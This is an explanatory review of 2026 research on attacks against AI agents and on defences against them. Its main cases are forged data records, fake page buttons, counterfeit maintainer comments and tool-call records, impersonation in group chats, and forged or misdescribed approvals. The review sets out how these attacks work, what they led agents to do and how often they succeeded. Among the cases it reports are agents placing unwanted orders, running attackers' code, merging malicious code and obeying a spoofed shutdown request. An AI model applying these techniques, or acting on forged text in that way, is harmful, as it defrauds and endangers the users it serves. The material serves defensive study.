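
The researchers ran 1,000 trials with randomly chosen templates and pages, all on gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded in 2 percent of trials in the lowest Userness group and 70 percent in the highest.

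Templates that name the user might simply be better attacks, so the researchers also fitted a regression that accounts for the declared role. With p for the probability of success and U for Userness on a scale from 0 to 1, it gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84 (if the template declares a user) − 0.64 (if it declares a tool).

Among templates that declare the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so Userness helps predict success even when the declared role is known.

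### Does role confusion cause the obedience?

Ye and colleagues call this misperception "role confusion" and describe it as the mechanism behind prompt injection. Their evidence is narrower than that claim. They probed four open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters and ran the agent trials only on the smallest. The probes are linear, meaning they weigh and add the numbers in a hidden state, so they could miss a role that the model encodes in a more complicated way. The researchers also note that gpt-oss-20b separates its roles unusually cleanly, and that fewer models have a distinct linear signal for reasoning.

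Wording is a bigger problem because a template might raise Userness and separately make the command seem legitimate. Userness would then predict success without causing it. The regression accounts for the declared role but not for every other difference between templates. A more direct test would change the hidden states without changing the text.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, made edits of this kind, mainly on the older and smaller Qwen-2.5-7B. They studied a related distinction, whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process, such as a sentence the user wants summarised. From the average hidden states in the two cases, they calculated a "role direction":

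d = (μ_instruction − μ_data) / ‖μ_instruction − μ_data‖.

During an attack, the researchers reduced the hidden state's component along direction d whenever it exceeded its usual level on harmless prompts. This cut the success rate from 46 to 26 percent in a constructed set of attacks, but left it near its starting value of 34.6 percent in 240 runs of AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Using a different direction, calculated by comparing earlier runs in which attacks succeeded with runs in which they failed, lowered the Slack rate to 21.2 percent. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

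So a model can contain a signal about a command's role without that signal controlling what the model does in a realistic task. The direction that worked on Slack is hard to interpret, because it could reflect anything that differed between successful and failed attacks. Even the role direction seems to encode information besides role. When only that component was swapped between two genuine user requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, the chosen tool changed in 82 to 98 percent of cases at later layers. These results are evidence against a simple switch between instruction and data. They don't refute the claim about Userness, because neither study edited Userness directly.

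The association does appear in newer models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and scored how much injected text resembled the system role. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, where 0.5 is chance. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. The gap was smaller on Gemma, with 0.802 for successful attacks and 0.757 for failed ones.

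PIShield, a detector trained to detect whether an injection is present, showed the opposite pattern. On Qwen, it scored 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily both detect and reject a blatant attack. This result supports treating recognition and perception as separate, though the successful and failed attacks also differed in wording.

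A model sometimes appears to recognize an injection and still fails to defend against it. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Across eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, tasks and agent instructions absent from their training. In 47.0 percent of 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which the probe correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly discussed the risk but took no defensive action.

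Dong and colleagues also had software insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe raised an alarm. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this lowered attack success on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6 percent to zero. The defence appears to rely on the model's trust in its own reasoning, which forged reasoning also exploits. Their probe detects attacks rather than roles, so a model could still mistake a stranger for a user while the attack signal was strong. But role confusion doesn't explain well why an agent would name the danger and carry on, so it is probably one important cause of prompt injection among several.

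### Changing only the stated source

Models need to recognize where a text came from to decide which facts to use, as well as which commands to follow. If an old email and today's order give different quantities, a furniture maker's review agent should use the order. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make such distinctions when only the stated source changes.

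Each of the audit's 450 tasks asks the model for one next action. The audit checks three decisions: which tool the model chooses and two of the values it enters. The prompt already contains enough authorized evidence to determine the right answer. The researchers add one statement that either supports or competes with this answer, and label it as coming from a trusted current source or an untrusted external one. When they change the label, they keep the statement's wording, its position and the rest of the prompt the same.

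Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the decision in 5.4 percent of cases with a competing statement and 1.7 percent with a supporting one. For competing statements, the rate ranged from 0.8 percent on Qwen3-4B to 15.0 percent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These low rates do not prove that the models ignored the label, because a model that always found the right answer from the other evidence would also score zero. The direction of the changes shows that the models discounted untrusted statements to some extent. When a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0 percent of decisions changed from wrong to right and 1.2 percent from right to wrong.

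The models did not fully discount untrusted statements. The average error rate was 6.7 percent with no added statement, 9.5 percent with an untrusted competing statement and 12.2 percent with a trusted one, so the untrusted label removed about half of the extra errors. The 12.2 percent figure is less certain because it is debatable what a model should do when trusted sources contradict each other. An explicit policy in the prompt about which sources had authority reduced errors with untrusted competing statements from 14.9 to 9.5 percent.

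A correct action can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong source. In one task, a user authorized two bags for a flight, while an outdated preference said four. Qwen3-4B answered two when it had all the evidence, four when the researchers removed the user's authorization, and two again when they also removed the old preference. Liao and colleagues found this sequence of right, wrong and right in 2.4 percent of such comparisons. The furniture maker's agent could likewise pay the right amount today but use a stranger's figure when the order system is down.

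The audit shows that words about a source can influence a model's decisions, but not that models track where text really came from, because the source label was only text in the prompt. An attacker who can write to the context could type a similar label. The researchers built the tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so the percentages do not estimate how often deployed agents make these mistakes.

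### The Trust Region Effect

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, kept an injection's wording fixed and varied its location. They built 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 possible locations such as documentation files, web pages and chat messages. They counted only runs in which the agent read the injected text, so a location could not look safe merely because the agent never opened it.

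They found that agents follow the same instruction more readily in some places than in others, which they call the Trust Region Effect. On average, GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often in a project's documentation, meaning its README or TODO file, as in a code or data file. The size of the effect depended on the attacker's goal:

| Location | List every file on the system | Add insecure database code | Copy the system's account file |
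|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| TODO | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |

Instructions to delete the account file never succeeded from any of these locations. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o was most vulnerable to instructions in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was most vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries. Placing the instruction at the end of a document rather than the start raised the success rate against GPT-4o from 39.5 to 51.2 percent, but barely changed the rate against GPT-5.4 in coding tasks.

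Text from all these locations reaches the model through tools, so a ranking of roles gives it equal authority. The differences suggest that models distinguish between sources within the tool role. This is sometimes reasonable, because documentation exists partly to tell developers what to do, and a coding agent that ignored it would be less useful. The coding tasks also told the agent to skim any setup notes and documentation before starting, which may have increased the weight it gave them. Guo, Liu and colleagues measured behaviour rather than hidden states, and they say they did not directly measure any internal notion of trust.

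The study also shows that it is hard to tell why an attack failed. In the tool-use tasks, GPT-4o ignored the injection in 81.3 percent of failed attacks and explicitly refused it in 0.7 percent. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8 percent and refused it in 33.2 percent. A refusal suggests that the model recognized the attack. A model that perceived the text's role accurately would ignore the injection, but an agent in the middle of a long task might ignore it too.

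With the fixed wording, three of the eight models in the study (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5) followed the injection in at most 2.6 percent of runs in any of the three areas. In coding runs, Grok 4.6 followed it 14.4 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.0 percent. Claude Opus 5 never followed it in the tool-use tasks, which the researchers built from AgentDojo, but the forgeries that Edelman and colleagues tested worked on the same model in almost 30 percent of AgentDojo's office tasks. The model seems to recognize some forms of attack rather than reliably identify the role a text comes from, although the two studies used different tasks and attacker goals.

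## Forged senders, identifiers and tool results

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose the furniture maker's clerk asks the mail agent to enter this week's invoices from the timber supplier and ignore everything else. A stranger emails the accounts address and formats part of the message body to look like a second email, sent by the timber supplier, with an invoice that lists the stranger's bank account. If the model reads that body as two emails, it enters the false invoice because the clerk asked for the supplier's invoices.

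This is agent data injection, which Choi and colleagues have studied in the most detail. The model mistakes a stranger's words for trusted information from the mail service or the agent's own software. An ordinary lie, such as a supplier overstating a bill in the body of an email, appears where readers expect the supplier's own claims. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction when discussing a study of job applicants who hid invented experience in their résumés, because the screening model correctly treated that text as the applicant's words.

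Most protections guard the boundary between instructions and data. Agent data injection never crosses that boundary, because the attacker's text starts as untrusted data and passes for trusted data. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the clerk's request won't flag the entry of an invoice that appears to come from the timber supplier. An instruction hierarchy doesn't help much either, because the sender field and the body arrive in the same tool result and so have the same rank.

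### Why a model accepts punctuation that a parser rejects

Tools often return data in JSON, a format that puts field names and text in quotation marks and each record in braces. The program that reads JSON, called a parser, follows fixed rules. If an email's body contains a quotation mark, the tool puts an escape character in front of it so the parser treats the mark as part of the text. The parser therefore finds one email, no matter how a stranger lays out the body.

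The model receives the same characters but infers from the overall pattern, rather than from fixed rules, where one record stops and the next begins. A passage with the usual field names in the usual order therefore looks like a record to the model even if its punctuation is wrong. Choi and colleagues call a character sequence a probabilistic delimiter if the tool treats it as plain text and the model treats it as structure. Repairing the tokenizer would not remove this weakness in JSON, because JSON's quotation marks and braces are already ordinary text.

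To measure the effect, the researchers wrote 157 test cases, 112 in JSON and 45 in the format that a web agent uses to describe a page. Most of the JSON came from real calendar, file-storage, email and GitHub data. The model had to answer a simple question, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events the calendar held, and an attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's value. These are the attack success rates without a defence, on models released or previewed in 2025:

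| Model | JSON | Web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON rates range from 31.3 to 43.3 percent, and the web rates from 33.3 to 100 percent. Every web rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that each model was tested on a small number of web attacks, so the exact order of the models by web rate means little.

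Two further tests suggest that a convincing overall shape matters more than correct punctuation in JSON forgeries. On GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the forgery's JSON punctuation with substitutes, some of which have no structural meaning in JSON, and the success rate stayed between 35.8 and 43.3 percent. Across the six models, forgeries that formed a complete record succeeded 31.3 to 43.3 percent of the time, while those that added loose fields succeeded 11.8 to 20.0 percent of the time.

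The web results support this explanation less well. Real web agents do not escape the punctuation in their page descriptions, so the attacker could copy it exactly. The rates in the table come from these exact copies. When the attacker used substitute punctuation, success on GPT-5.2 fell from 100 percent to between 20.0 and 53.3 percent. Escaping might therefore reduce these attacks on web agents, but many would still succeed.

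### A button, a maintainer and a finished review

Choi and colleagues also attacked products that people use. In each demonstration, the model mistook a different piece of a stranger's text for trusted data.

The first attack used a false page element. A web agent converts a page into a numbered list of its buttons and passages. The model chooses a number, and the agent's software looks it up in a private table and clicks the matching element. On a test shopping site, a product review convinced the model that the page had a button for reading more reviews. The number given for this fake button belonged to the real purchase button, so when a user asked for a summary of the reviews, the agent placed an order. The private table was correct, and the software clicked the element whose number the model had chosen. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser,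 which all number elements in sequence, so an attacker could predict the right number. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives each element a random identifier.

The second demonstration used a forged comment from a project maintainer. A developer with a software error asked a coding agent to apply the fix that the maintainer had recommended in a GitHub discussion. Anyone can comment there, so limiting the agent to the maintainer's advice was a sensible precaution, and the agents generally refused commands from ordinary commenters. But one stranger's comment included text that looked like a separate comment by a maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all accepted it and ran the stranger's command on the developer's machine. The attack depended on the precaution because it exploited the agents' trust in maintainers.

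In the third, the attacker forged a record of the agent's own actions. A contributor to a software project submits a proposed change with a written description, and the agent has to fetch the code before deciding whether to merge it. The attacker's description imitated the record of a completed tool call, including a harmless-looking result. The same three coding agents took this as proof that they had already fetched the code, so they reviewed the harmless version and merged the real, malicious code. The furniture maker's review agent relies on a similar record when it checks whether it has already compared an invoice with the order.

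All the coding agents asked the user for approval first, but their explanations repeated the false belief, so the approval offered little protection. The vendors also could not rely on keeping their formats secret. The researchers could observe some formats directly or recover them from the software, and they persuaded the models to reveal those that exist only on the vendor's servers.

These demonstrations show that the attacks can work in real products, but not how often they succeed. Forged error messages can also mislead coding agents. According to Darinor's *Agentjacking* (2026), Tenet Security showed in June 2026 that one fake error report, submitted through a public address of the monitoring service Sentry, could lead Claude Code, Cursor and Codex to run an attacker's code.

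### What the vendors did

According to *Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, the researchers notified the vendors in January 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper appeared in July. FPT IS also cites lead researcher Woohyuk Choi, who told *The Hacker News* that month that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned". By then, nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

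The purchase attack still worked on newer models. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection*, a post on the research group's website, that it succeeded in Claude's browser agent with Claude Opus 4.8, and FPT IS adds that it worked with Claude Sonnet 5. In the test that FPT IS describes, Opus 4.8 recognised the attack only after its first click had placed the order. It then identified the disguised button, named the planted review as an injection and refused to click "OK" on the receipt.

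Anthropic has since opened Claude in Chrome to all paying customers. Claude Marketplaces' *Claude in Chrome opens to everyone* (2026), a newsletter of 31 August, mentions a safety classifier that screens the agent's autonomous actions. The classifier is a general safeguard, and its value here would depend on whether it can distinguish a purchase the user wanted from one caused by a false button. Of the published fixes, the one in ChatGPT Atlas still has the best evidence behind it.

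### Nine configurations on GPT-5.2

Choi and colleagues then tested complete agents. They adapted AgentDojo so that its tools returned JSON, kept 96 of its user tasks and added 108 attacks that forged trusted data. For comparison, they also ran AgentDojo's 935 existing instruction injections. Every agent used the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

Without any added defence, the instruction injections succeeded 0.2 percent of the time and the data injections 49.1 percent. No defence let more than 0.7 percent of the instruction injections through. The results for data injection were very different:

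| Defence | How it works | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training only | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier looks for injected commands in the input | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | A planner sets the steps, and separate agents carry them out | 40.7% |
| Nonces | Software adds a random suffix to field names | 28.7% |
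| CaMeL, no policy | The model that chooses tools never reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also labels data by origin and checks the labels | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tool calls and values are allowed | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks indirect influence of untrusted data | 0.0% |

The classifier at the top flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections, which contain no commands for it to detect. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 data injections through and sent the other 14 to a human. It correctly identified the forged data as the problem in only one of those 14. For the other 13 it gave unrelated reasons, which could easily lead a reviewer to look in the wrong place.

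Fixing the plan in advance, as IsolateGPT does, protects the order of the steps but not the values passed between them. The furniture maker's plan might be to read the invoice, find the account number and prepare the payment, and a forged email can change the account number without changing that plan. Choi and colleagues suspect that IsolateGPT's small improvement came from its executor agents, which had few other tasks and may have tracked the structure of the data more closely.

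Separating the two models in CaMeL also leaves a gap. The model that reads untrusted text cannot call tools, but it has to report who sent an email, and a forged record can make it report the wrong person. The normal version of CaMeL should have caught more of these cases with its labels, but the researchers reported a bug in the implementation that lost the labels when the reading model extracted a value. The 23.1 percent is therefore a poor guide to what a correct version would achieve.

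With 108 attacks, each one accounts for almost a percentage point. Progent, CaMeL without a policy and CaMeL's normal version differ by at most three attacks, which is too few to rank them from this table.

CaMeL's strict version stopped all 108, but utility fell from 86.5 to 36.5 percent, or from 83 of the 96 tasks to 35. Utility stayed at 81.4 percent with Progent and 83.3 percent with nonces. A furniture maker would probably be better off with no agent than with one that could finish only a third of its accounts work, unless the company applied the strict rules only to payments.

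The contrast between 0.2 and 49.1 percent is good evidence that defences against commands do not work against forged data, but weaker evidence that forged data is hundreds of times more dangerous. AgentDojo's instruction injections are public, and model developers have had time to train against attacks like them, whereas Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections for this study and fitted them to the tools' format. Better instruction injections succeed far more often than 0.2 percent of the time. The forged user requests that Edelman and colleagues tested succeeded in almost half of AgentDojo's office tasks on GPT-5.4. Also, some data injections count as successful when the agent merely gives the user a false answer.

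### Where a nonce helps

A nonce is an unpredictable value generated for one use. In the JSON tests, the software added a six-character nonce to the end of every field name and told the model to trust only fields that had it. A stranger who writes an email cannot know which nonce the software will generate when the agent later reads it. If the nonce uses lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities. In the web tests, the nonce replaced the element's number, as in ChatGPT Atlas.

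On single questions, this cut the attack success rate to between 0.0 and 3.0 percent on JSON and to zero on web data. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed for the OpenAI and Google models, but on JSON it dropped by 7.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers also gave the attacker the correct nonce. On web data, the attack's success rate returned to between 60.0 and 100 percent, as expected if unpredictability was providing the protection. On JSON, it stayed at 3.0 percent or below. A forgery with the right suffix should satisfy the rule the model was given, so something besides the secret must have helped, perhaps the extra instruction or the unfamiliar field names. Choi and colleagues count the JSON result in the method's favour, but a defence that works for an unknown reason could stop working on another model.

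In complete agents, nonces only reduced the attack success rate from 49.1 to 28.7 percent. The attacks they stopped required the model to read the forged text as a particular field, such as the sender of an email. Most of the attacks that still worked added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. When asked for the total of all transactions, the model added up everything that looked like a transaction without checking each item's suffix, so it included the forged item even though its nonce was wrong or missing.

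So a nonce protects a question like "who sent this invoice?" better than a question like "how much do we owe this week?" For the second question, the furniture maker can easily have ordinary software do the sum instead. A parser reads only the real entries, so a fake invoice inside an email's body would not reach the total.

Nonces also need a structured format, with named fields or numbered elements to attach to. Choi and colleagues note that nonces cannot protect unstructured formats such as Markdown, where line breaks and bold type separate items. One of the GitHub tools in the false-maintainer demonstration can return comments as this kind of plain text.

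Another approach is to delete anything from untrusted fields that could pass for a delimiter. Because so many substitutes for the real delimiter work, the filter has to remove a wide range of punctuation that is common in ordinary data, which breaks links and file paths. In the tests on single questions, stripping cut attack success to at most 3.0 percent on JSON and 26.7 percent on web data. However, accuracy without an attack fell from 81.2–84.8 percent to 67.9–72.3 percent on JSON, and from 97.8–100 percent to 67.2–80.6 percent on web data. Stripping is a poor choice for the furniture maker because it can break an invoice's link to the delivery note, and nonces give similar protection on the same questions with less loss of accuracy.

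### Impersonation in shared channels

Group chats make it harder to tell who sent a message, because people with very different authority write in the same place. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Code, connected to Slack, could mistake part of an ordinary member's message for a separate message from the channel's administrator. When the user asked for a summary of the channel, the agent attributed that text to the administrator.

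Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to forge anything because the application supplies the false signal. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested OpenClaw, an agent program that can use its owner's files, email and chat accounts. They ran it on a real server with test accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and Gmail, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker had five goals, including forwarding private email, switching off the firewall and transferring cryptocurrency. The benchmark has 169 cases, and these are the attack success rates for each place where the attacker's content appeared:

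| Where the content appeared | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

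Group-chat messages succeeded in all 75 attempts, one for each combination of three chat services, five goals and five models. The attacker only had to be a member of the group, address the agent and ask. This worked even though the attacker's account had never been paired with the agent and could not message it privately.

Zhao and colleagues found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. The program gave every group member's messages the user role, the same as the owner's, while emails and documents arrived as tool results. By default, it also accepted messages from anyone in the group. A model that followed its instruction hierarchy perfectly would still have given the stranger the owner's authority. OpenClaw separately restricts which tools non-owners can use, but this did not prevent the stranger's messages from influencing the model.

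The researchers call the difference in roles "one principal proximate cause", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The group messages were also direct requests, whereas the emails, documents and tutorials mostly hid the attacker's goal inside other material, which the agent came across while working on something else for its owner. Sending the same group messages with the tool role would separate the two explanations. The repository figures are also uncertain, because each model faced only four cases.

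Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious input and a gate that allowed each tool call, blocked it or sent it to a human. With seven rules written for this setup, no attack achieved its goal on GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested with the defence. In 123 ordinary tasks from another benchmark, the gate interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. The rules were designed with the benchmark's attacks in mind, and many of the tools in the ordinary tasks fell outside them, so neither figure is much evidence of how the defence would work at a company with different accounts to protect. The gate also doesn't correct the mistaken identity, so a stranger with the owner's role could still ask for anything the rules do not cover.

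A display name is even weaker evidence of identity, because on many chat services the account holder can change it at will. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which Shapira and colleagues attacked OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory for two weeks in 2026. An attacker changed a display name to impersonate someone the agent trusted, then contacted the agent in a different channel. The agent accepted the false identity, and the attacker gained full control of the agent's own identity and of the rules about who could direct it. Maiti also reports that, in the same study, an agent obeyed shutdown instructions from a spoofed identity, and another impersonation led an agent to send defamatory material to its entire mailing list.

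These are single cases, so they don't show how often such an attack would work, but they point to a fault that software can correct. Chat services also give each account an identifier that its holder cannot edit, and the application can compare it with the owner's identifier before assigning a role. Maiti's design for a healthcare company passes such details to the model in a metadata envelope, separate from the message. If the furniture maker's manager approves invoices over chat, the payment software should check the account identifier itself instead of relying on the model to judge the sender's name.

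## Counterfeit approvals

After the furniture maker's software identifies the account that sent a message, it still has to determine whether the message permits a payment. In an approval, someone with the authority to decide permits one exact action at a particular time and within a scope, which is the set of conditions on the approval's use. For example, the scope might be one payment, before Friday, to the bank account on the invoice. The payment agent cannot observe the approval itself, so it has to infer it from a record.

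The inference can fail in four ways:

| Defect | How it could happen at the furniture maker | What the company would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| No one approved | A supplier's email states that the manager has already approved the invoice | Whether the record came from the approval system |
| The approver lacked authority | A warehouse clerk approves an invoice that only the finance manager may approve | Whether this person may approve this payment |
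| The approval was for another action | The manager approved invoice 118, and the agent uses the approval to pay invoice 119 | Whether the payment matches the approved one in every detail |
| A real approval rested on a false description | The manager approves a payment to the timber supplier, but the account number behind the summary is a stranger's | Whether the screen took its text from the payment itself |

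An approval has to pass all of these checks. Requiring a signature from the approval system would expose the approval the supplier invented, but it would not catch the approval of invoice 118 or the one the manager gave after reading a false summary, because both have valid signatures. An expired or withdrawn approval belongs in the same category as an approval for another action, because the payment is outside the scope of what the manager permitted.

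*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) recounts a case from the *Agents of Chaos* study in which the approver lacked authority. An agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations were real, but they came from the person requesting the reset, who did not own the agent.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause to ask the user for approval, most of them for a single command or call.

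### A forged approval in a four-agent pipeline

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested forged approvals in a chain much like the furniture maker's. A Supervisor, which is ordinary software, passes each task to three other components in a fixed order. The Researcher retrieves and summarises documents, the Validator approves or refuses the task, and the Executor carries it out on a database of 1,000 email records. The Researcher and the Validator both used Gemma 4 31B. The team ran each attack three times on the full set of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, which covered 13 types of action.

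The Executor had two checks, which the researchers could switch on or off. One required a single-use token that was tied to the task and signed with a secret key. The other was a policy program that separately determined whether the action was allowed, without reading any retrieved text.

In one attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, and the Validator read the resulting summary without knowing its source. In the other, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and approved everything, and the attacker also held the signing key.

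| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks executed | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in a document | Off | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval in a document | On | 0% | 49.1% |
| Compromised Validator | Off | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised Validator | On | 0% | 0% |

The forged approval never caused an unsafe action, even without the checks, because the Validator refused every unsafe task. But the Validator also refused about half of the legitimate tasks, apparently because the claim of prior approval made the surrounding content look suspicious. It refused 59.3 percent of them without the checks and 49.1 percent with them. The checks cannot explain this drop, because they can only stop a task after the Validator has approved it. The Validator's decisions varied between runs, and the 95 percent intervals overlap (52.7 to 65.8 and 28.1 to 70.0). At the furniture maker,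 a stranger who forged an approval might delay about half of the real invoices, even without getting a false one paid.

The researchers then put an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer was another call to the same model, instructed to remove claims that someone had already approved the task. With the Executor's checks on, the share of legitimate tasks blocked fell from 49.1 to 7.4 percent, which suggests that the forged claim had caused most of the refusals. The Validator also began to approve 4.2 percent of unsafe tasks, but the Executor stopped those. In a separate test on 120 cases, the Observer told forged from clean text every time, but the forgery was conspicuous, so this success may not carry over to subtler ones. An authorization claim can also mislead when nobody has forged it. Hu (2026) found in *Silence Is Endorsement* that ordinary summaries can drop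 the note that nobody verified the claim, and later reviewers then approve more often.

Most of the figures for the compromised Validator follow from the design. Its routine never called the model, so it bypassed the review every time, and an Executor without checks could not refuse. With the checks on, the main policy used the labels the researchers used to grade the tasks, so it necessarily refused exactly the tasks labeled unsafe. A second policy, written by hand without access to the labels, also let no unsafe task through. This is better evidence, although the same team wrote both that policy and the tasks, and the two policies agreed on all 60 tasks.

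Safin and colleagues also tested each check alone against the compromised Validator, in a single run of the 60 tasks. The token check alone gave the same result as no checks, and the policy alone gave the same result as both checks together. This too follows from the set-up, since an attacker with the key can sign a valid token. Tokens should still prevent forgery and reuse by an attacker without the key, but the study did not test that case. The experiment measured how one model reacted to one obvious forgery.

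### Tying an approval to one action

An independent policy can establish that the furniture maker allows payments to the timber supplier, but not that the manager approved this one. Approval binding addresses this by tying an approval to one exact action, so that nobody can use it for another. Banks already do this under European rules from 2018, which require the code that approves a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee. Changing either makes the code invalid.

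Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to agents. On their criterion, an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if it commits to exactly the action that runs. Their design puts a gateway on a separate computer between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a payment, the gateway writes the request in a standard form Δ, which includes the tool, every argument, the user, the session and an expiry time. It then computes a digest

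h = H(Δ),

a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any detail of Δ changes. The manager's phone displays the payment and signs a message containing h and a nonce. The gateway then executes the copy of Δ that it stored. If the agent comes back with a different account number, the new request Δ′ has a different digest, and the gateway refuses it.

Kodathala and colleagues tested four ways to misuse an approval after a person had given it: changing the arguments, using it twice, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a file link. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a run or session, but none succeeded against the full design. The researchers call this result expected, because an approval that specifies the whole action leaves nothing to substitute. They also proved the binding property with Tamarin, a program for analysing security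 protocols. The proof assumes that the approver reads the trusted details, that an attacker cannot register a device first, and that the approval page shows the same action that the phone signs. When they dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

Many developer tools lack this protection. The researchers audited ten agent frameworks and runtimes and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Binding held in three, including the one in version 0.23.1 of OpenAI's Agents SDK. It failed in a fourth only against someone able to edit the stored sessions. In the other four, another party or component could change the action after it was approved. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state let one approval execute an action twice, which for the furniture maker would mean a second payment. A team can close some of these gaps in its own code, so the findings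 apply to the tools' defaults and not necessarily to every product built on them.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that shows a harmless payee while the user decides, then substitutes another as the form leaves the browser. The paper's remedy is to wait until that moment to make the last comparison between the approved and outgoing values, ignoring trivial differences such as spacing, and to ask the user again if the payee or the sum has changed.

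The effect of a request can change after someone approves it, even if the request itself does not. If the manager approves a payment to "the supplier's default account" and someone then edits the supplier's record, the same request sends the money elsewhere. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent and argues that people should approve the resolved effect, in this case the account number. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further by having the application specify what may change and what must stay the same, as a reference for checking the agent's execution.

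### Who writes the text on the approval screen

Binding does not help a manager who approves the wrong payment because the screen misdescribes it. In many products the agent writes this description, as the coding agents did in the forged code-review case. A trusted display instead uses separate software to generate the description from the action that will run.

Kodathala and colleagues compared the two kinds of screen using 609 attack pairings from AgentDojo, in which the agent described the user's real request while submitting the attacker's. Against a simulated approver who compared the screen with the task, the attack succeeded 54 percent of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3 percent of the time with the trusted screen, all through actions that the policy allowed without asking. The trusted screen also showed the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and the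 attack still succeeded 54 percent of the time against a simulated approver who believed that explanation. Removing the box cut this to 5 percent.

Some companies let a language model approve actions, so the researchers also gave 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests to 15 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. In one attack, an agent asked to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden copy to a stranger. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description, which left out the copy, and all 15 refused it when shown the trusted display. Across all the attacks, the models refused 30 percent of the time with the agent's description and 98 percent with the trusted display. They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests with the trusted display and none with the agent's description. Most of those refusals cited placeholder text that the researchers had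 used instead of real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2 percent.

These results concern models and simulated people. The simulations also suggest that neither binding nor a better display stops an agent that keeps sending requests until the approver slips. Even with limits on the number of requests, such an agent succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time.

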